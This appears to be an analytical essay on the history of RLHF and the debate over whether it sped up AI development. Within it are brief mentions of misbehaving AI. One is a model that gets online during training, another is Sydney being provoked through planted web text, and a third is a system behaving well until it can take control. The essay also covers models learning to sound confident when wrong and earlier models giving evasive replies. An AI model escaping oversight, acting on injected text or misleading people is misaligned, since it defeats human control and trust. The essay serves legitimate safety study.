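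In the broader-impacts section of "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (April 2022), Anthropic's researchers hope to have shown that AI can become safer and more useful together, "without performance costs". They name censorship, fraud and misinformation as possible misuses. They also worry that ordinary businesses, without any malice, could train models to hold users' attention or persuade them. They expect the broadest effect to be cultural, since models that write like people could unpredictably magnify some parts of human culture and shrink others. The section does not mention jobs, even though the researchers had just compared their assistant with professional writers.

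### DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind's two papers from 2022 are about answers people can check and rules they can read. For the first, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google Search. Paid raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

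GopherCite's answers passed both tests for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that WebGPT also used. Each set had only about 120 questions, so the margin of error is 6 or 7 points. The team then let the model reply "I don't know" when its best answer had a low reward score. When it declined to answer about a third of the questions, the results rose to 90% and 80%. The reward model used to train the system can therefore also help users tell when to distrust it, which is a useful by-product of RLHF.

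The main risk the paper discusses is that a supported answer may be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative, compared with 21% for the original model. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a model that must quote a source can hardly do better here, since nobody publishes pages saying that the drink doesn't give you wings. They also warn of cherry-picked quotations, unreliable sources and majority opinions presented as fact. These risks all concern accuracy, and the paper has no broader-impacts section and does not discuss misuse or rival developers.

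Six months later, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow, a conversational assistant with 70 billion parameters. The team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Some raters chose the best of several replies, while others tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. The team trained separate reward models for preferences and for rules, and used both in reinforcement learning.

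Raters found that Sparrow's evidence supported its factual answers 78% of the time, and they got it to break a rule in 8% of their attempts. Narrow rules also made raters' judgments more consistent. Their agreement was 0.53 on specific rules and 0.37 on a general rule against harm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare its raters upsetting conversations, and a web search often found convincing support for answers that broke them.

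Sparrow's rules apply to one reply at a time, so they cannot catch a bias that is visible only across many replies. A model could obey the rule against stereotypes and still hardly ever mention women when asked about notable scientists. The researchers tested for this with questions that a model can answer in line with a stereotype or against it. With $n_r$ answers that reinforce the stereotype and $n_c$ that challenge it, their score amounts to

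$$s = \frac{n_r - n_c}{n_r + n_c}.$$

A model that gives stereotyped answers half the time scores 0. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to gender, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10, or from 53 stereotyped answers in every 100 to 55. On BBQ, the team also used questions where the right answer is "I don't know", and adjusted the score to favor models that gave that answer. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and bias increased in 10 of 11 categories, with larger effects for age, disability and physical appearance.

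Much of the increase in bias on BBQ seems to have come from Sparrow's greater willingness to answer. Raters who choose the most helpful reply presumably tend to pass over "I don't know", so a gain in helpfulness may have produced the bias. Anthropic found no clear change in bias from its own training, though Bai and colleagues doubted that their tests could detect one.

Glaese and colleagues write that their methods "could be used to enforce harmful rules as easily as beneficial ones". A government could, for example, add a rule against criticizing its leaders. The researchers want developers to settle who controls the rules, whether the people affected share that control, and whether those people can see which rules apply. DeepMind staff wrote Sparrow's rules with the help of legal and other experts, and the researchers say future versions need input from more people.

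### Constitutional AI

Anthropic replaced most of the human work on harmlessness in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked harmful questions of a model trained only to be helpful. They then showed it one of 16 written principles and had it criticize and rewrite its reply. One question was how to steal from a grocery store, which InstructGPT had answered with advice about bar codes. The model first suggested taking small items while the store was busy. After one round of criticism, it condemned theft and recommended food banks. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these rewritten replies.

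In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team combined about 183,000 of these AI judgments with 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, all still made by people. It then trained a reward model on both and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

At a given level of helpfulness, the new models were less harmful than those trained on human labels, and they almost never dodged a question. The test somewhat favored them, because the researchers now told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new models also used stock phrases, for example telling a person who had asked a racist question that they were "valued and worthy".

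*Constitutional AI* aimed to make the goals of training easier to see. It stated them in 16 principles that anyone can read, whereas nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels teach a model by reading them. Having such a short list also makes the method easier to misuse. A developer who wanted to change what counted as harmful could rewrite a page of instructions and run the training again, instead of collecting tens of thousands of new comparisons, as Anthropic's April assistant would have required.

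The team acknowledges this, writing that each step from prompting to RLHF to written principles has helped "lower the barrier to training AI models that behave in ways their creators intend", and so has made it easier "to train pernicious systems". The method's first stage is especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning. A malicious developer would still need a capable model that follows instructions, but by then several companies had one.

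Bai and colleagues add a risk that does not depend on bad intentions. If developers need less human feedback, they can release systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed, and may miss failures that a crowdworker would have noticed. However, fewer people have to do the work of getting a model to say vile things.

### How the three laboratories treated better performance

All three laboratories welcomed answers that people preferred, but they differed on whether a more capable model was also a danger:

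| Laboratory | As a benefit | As a risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Small models trained on feedback beat much larger ones, at low cost | Job loss (2020 and 2021) and easier misuse (2022) |
| Anthropic | Large models score better on benchmarks after alignment training | Others may use the findings to improve capabilities (2021); helpful models are easier to misuse (April 2022) |
| DeepMind | Answers are better supported, and raters prefer them | Neither 2022 paper names one; Sparrow's concern is who controls the rules |

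Anthropic had a reason to announce its benchmark results, because many people suspected that safety would make models worse and Anthropic hoped others would copy its methods. DeepMind's 2022 papers do not claim that their training improved general ability, so the question of whether such a gain might be dangerous hardly arose. The absence of this claim did not reflect a settled view at DeepMind, since the 2018 agenda written there had presented alignment as a way to make AI useful for most work done on computers.

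Anthropic's position shifted within a few months. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues warned that their comparison of training methods might help people who did not care about safety. The April 2022 paper was more useful to such people, because it provided much of the data and a complete recipe for improving a large model, but its broader-impacts section does not repeat the warning.

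## The dispute over investment and competition after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free chatbot on a public website. Reuters reported that the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and that the bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft, which had just announced a further investment in OpenAI, presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing.

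In the earlier papers, competition mostly meant competition between training methods. After ChatGPT, critics asked whether a method meant to make AI safer had drawn money and companies into a race to build stronger AI. Much of the argument took place in forum comments and interviews, and much of the evidence is therefore the participants' own estimates.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had long believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to take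 control. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to took little interest in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

His account adds history that the papers leave out. In 2017 he considered using only simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. He writes that the 2020 summarization project polished the method until it "seemed to be production-ready", and that some of the team then began applying it to products. The summarization paper had advised studying possible harms thoroughly before putting its models into products.

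Christiano claims several benefits for the early work:

- Researchers can study harder alignment problems more productively once someone has built the basic solution. Few people will work on a flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw.
- More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, need the same parts, especially a reward learned from an expensive human judge.
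- Turning theory into working systems builds skills that alignment researchers will need later, even if the eventual solution looks very different.

He then answers the objection that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so hastens the arrival of dangerous systems. His first reply is that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers had cruder fixes for obvious problems. He expected the method to become more important, but thought that by then other people would have had good reason to develop it.

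His second reply is that leaving AI bad at doing what people want is a poor way to hold it back. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

His third reply is that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He also thinks that most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. He therefore expected faster progress later to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, half to two thirds of the delay would later be lost, leaving a net delay of four to six months. By then he thought even this partial delay was worth having, because governments had begun to prepare.

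Other critics said that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. Some critics considered RLHF less safe than imitation. He replied that this is probably false when the two models are equally useful, though he was uncertain. He conceded the most to people who think the whole approach can't work, writing that if they were right, it would be a powerful argument against RLHF because most of the benefits he claims would not be real.

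In a comment, he said the objection he found most compelling was that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work at small scale. The follow-up methods that RLHF was supposed to make possible did not work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected them to become interesting on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. This concession weakens his case for the second benefit on his list and part of the first.

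### The $10 billion estimate

The sharpest reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted it. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. The figure covered the whole industry, including money Google moved around internally, not just investment in OpenAI.

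When Christiano called the number unreasonable, Habryka showed what it would take to support it. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. In billions of dollars, that gives

$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 500 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 125.$$

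ChatGPT would then have to account for 8% to 20% of the part that depended on products. Habryka found this easy to believe because ChatGPT was the most successful AI product to date.

All three inputs are guesses, and Habryka made the estimate before he did the arithmetic, so the calculation shows only that $10 billion is not absurd. Another commenter thought the totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest a total of about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups and other new organizations gives $150 billion, and ChatGPT would then need to account for 27% of the product-dependent part to reach $10 billion.

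Christiano had a more general complaint. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, then so should the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions, the way OpenAI released GPT-3 and much else, and the credits would add up to far more than the variation they are supposed to explain. He later pointed out a flaw in this himself. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their effects do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each have moved it by $10 billion:

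$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100.$$

Another reader gave the simpler example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. Each is then responsible for the whole company, so their shares of the credit add up to 200%. Similarly, ChatGPT could have had a large effect even if many other things did too.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion, which was 2 to 5% of the total. The two then converted their views into time:

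| Who | What the estimate covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano added the first of these estimates in a footnote long after he wrote the post, and called it a wild guess. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, so his two figures are consistent.

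Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought this money would go more directly toward building artificial general intelligence, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his numbers the method brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. That is many times Christiano's figure for his own contribution, though the difference is a matter of weeks.

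Habryka also worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing AI laboratories and thought that regulation would be much harder with both committed to AI. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and startling products can make the public want regulation.

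### How much of the success came from RLHF

Habryka thought he and Christiano probably disagreed most on whether ChatGPT could have succeeded without RLHF. Christiano credited its success to OpenAI's decisions to train it to talk to ordinary people instead of serving developers through an API, make it easy to try, and release it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

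Christiano's main evidence was a comparison between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on the outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

That comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data between the models, as commenters pointed out. The first model also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to such ratings, but not how a model would do without them. It may also measure the wrong thing. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones, and preventing bad answers could matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

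Habryka soon saw a real-world test in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies within days of its launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a company could sell a chatbot trained with RLHF but not one trained only with supervised learning. Another commenter noticed that Sydney often repeated itself, a fault that earlier models without RLHF did not share, and concluded that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney also read live web pages, where some users were planting text to provoke it. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because its behavior had several possible causes and Gwern was only guessing about its training.

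John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT and had worked on WebGPT, gave better evidence in a May 2024 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. Asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, he answered, "Not exactly." He said an outsider with access to the GPT-3.5 base model could have come "decently close", but not with only one round of training on human-written examples. Without reinforcement learning, people would have had to correct the model's own outputs and retrain it on the corrected versions several times, which he said "looks a bit more like RL".

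Schulman also thought that adding a chat window to OpenAI's existing instruction-following model would have come fairly close to ChatGPT. That supports Christiano's view that the interface mattered, but OpenAI had also trained the earlier model with reinforcement learning, and Schulman considered it less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and about its own limits.

The chat format also improved training by making the human feedback better. Schulman said that labelers found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text "in a nice or helpful way", while most people have an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. It is therefore hard to divide the credit neatly between the interface and the feedback.

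On this evidence, repeatedly collecting human judgments of a model's own outputs and training on them was probably essential to ChatGPT, while reinforcement learning in the narrow sense probably was not. WebGPT's results with best-of-64 sampling had suggested the same. This favors Christiano if the question is about the algorithm, and Habryka if it is about the whole line of research, which developed both the algorithm and the practice of collecting and training on human judgments.

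Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little to revenue was also explicitly about early 2023. By May 2024, according to Schulman, the current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, mostly because of training after pretraining. On the usual Elo scale, that gain means people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. That training includes more than RLHF, but the gain suggests that the kind of work Christiano had called second-order soon became a main source of improvement.

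### Whether others would have built it soon

Habryka said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He overlooked DeepMind, which had described GopherCite and Sparrow by September 2022, but DeepMind is a doubtful counterexample because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model project on human feedback, had moved there. Habryka said he would be more impressed by teams with no such connection to Christiano.

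Some researchers with no link to OpenAI's project were working on a small scale, such as Böhm's and Jaques's teams in 2019. Google had also built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA. Schulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that these were good at conversation but better suited to fun, such as playing a character, than to work such as improving a user's code. The idea was therefore already known, but these researchers had not turned it into a general assistant.

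Christiano argued that Schulman would have built RLHF or something just as good, because he specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. Schulman himself says he changed direction after GPT-3. But he worked at the same company as Christiano, and his WebGPT project used reward models in the tradition of Christiano's team. Habryka added that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. His case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer unconnected to Christiano would have done.

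Christiano thought that GPT-4 would probably have caused the same public shock if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and according to Schulman, it had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The launch of ChatGPT therefore seems fairly unimportant in the long run.

The other question is what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF by 2022. GPT-4 is little evidence on that, because OpenAI fine-tuned it with the same set of methods. Without RLHF, GPT-4 would also have been less reliable, and its release in March 2023 would perhaps have been a smaller shock.

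One commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous capabilities, because they would not have. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm of that against the benefit. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October that RLHF was always going to happen at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration".

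This is a fair answer to the dilemma, but it limits the benefit of his work as much as the harm. If RLHF would have appeared a month later without him, he sped up its commercial use by only a month and gave safety researchers only a month's head start. The case for his work then depends on whether safety researchers used that month better than the companies did. His remark about follow-up methods that did not yet work on GPT-3 suggests that at first the researchers could not use it very well.

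### Whether developers would slow down

The harm a race does depends on how the developers in it behave. On December 11, 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano debated this on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected a "race to the bottom" and thought alignment researchers had little time. Christiano asked whether he meant that companies would spend too little on alignment or refuse to slow down.

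Christiano predicted that 5 to 50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5%, and added that it is hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident. His main concern was that the money would not buy useful research, because funders can't easily tell good alignment work from bad.

Christiano guessed that developers would delay for three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and for one to two years in a typical scenario where things were going badly. He thought developers kept up their pace in 2022 because their systems posed very little risk, and that convincing experiments would change their minds. Alfour doubted this, and expected companies to dismiss a failure in the laboratory as irrelevant to the system they had already deployed.

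In September 2026, OpenAI paused for 11 days after a model got online during training. The pause shows that a company in a race will stop for a safety incident, as Christiano expected, but it was much shorter than he had predicted for even a subtle risk. One incident at one company is not a fair test of a forecast about the whole industry, and later warnings could still lead to longer delays.

Alfour also feared that an aligned model could become part of a larger system of tools and other models that nobody had aligned, and Christiano agreed that RLHF would not help with that.

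### What the authors could have told readers

Habryka wrote that he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, more researchers interested in capabilities would already be working on RLHF. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. If his dates are right, people close to this research were discussing its commercial effect around the start of 2021, more than a year before the InstructGPT paper.

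Christiano could defend the papers for not discussing acceleration by citing his estimate that it amounted to a few days, since authors do not normally discuss effects that small. This defense is stronger for the early papers, written when nobody was selling the results, than for those of 2022, when OpenAI had paying customers who preferred the aligned models. A short passage explaining why the authors expected little acceleration would have let outsiders dispute the estimate before the release of ChatGPT rather than after it.

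In October 2023, Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that alignment is part of what makes AI usable, so extending it also contributes to AI's other harms, such as helping an authoritarian ruler govern without relying on many people. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been net negative, though he wasn't sure. He also said economic or military competition was the easiest way for people to end up rushing ahead with systems they do not feel they control. He still thought alignment work was worthwhile, because he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

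A July 2023 survey of RLHF's flaws by Casper and colleagues gives some support to both sides. It separates problems that better RLHF could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative labelers, from fundamental ones that would require a different method. People can't reliably judge very difficult work, for instance. In one study it cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. People can also be misled, so training on their approval can reward a model for sounding confident when it is wrong.

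Researchers learned many of these things by building and testing RLHF systems, as Christiano had hoped. But by the time of the survey, companies already relied on RLHF for their products. The survey also warns that limited budgets will push companies to cut corners on feedback, for example by using free data from their users, which can be biased or deliberately corrupted. More intense competition would presumably add to that pressure.

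Casper and colleagues call for a critical look at how RLHF as an alignment strategy relates to RLHF as an engineering tool, a question close to the one Christiano and Habryka debated. They also propose auditing and disclosure standards under which companies would publish certain details of their RLHF training so that outsiders could hold them to account.
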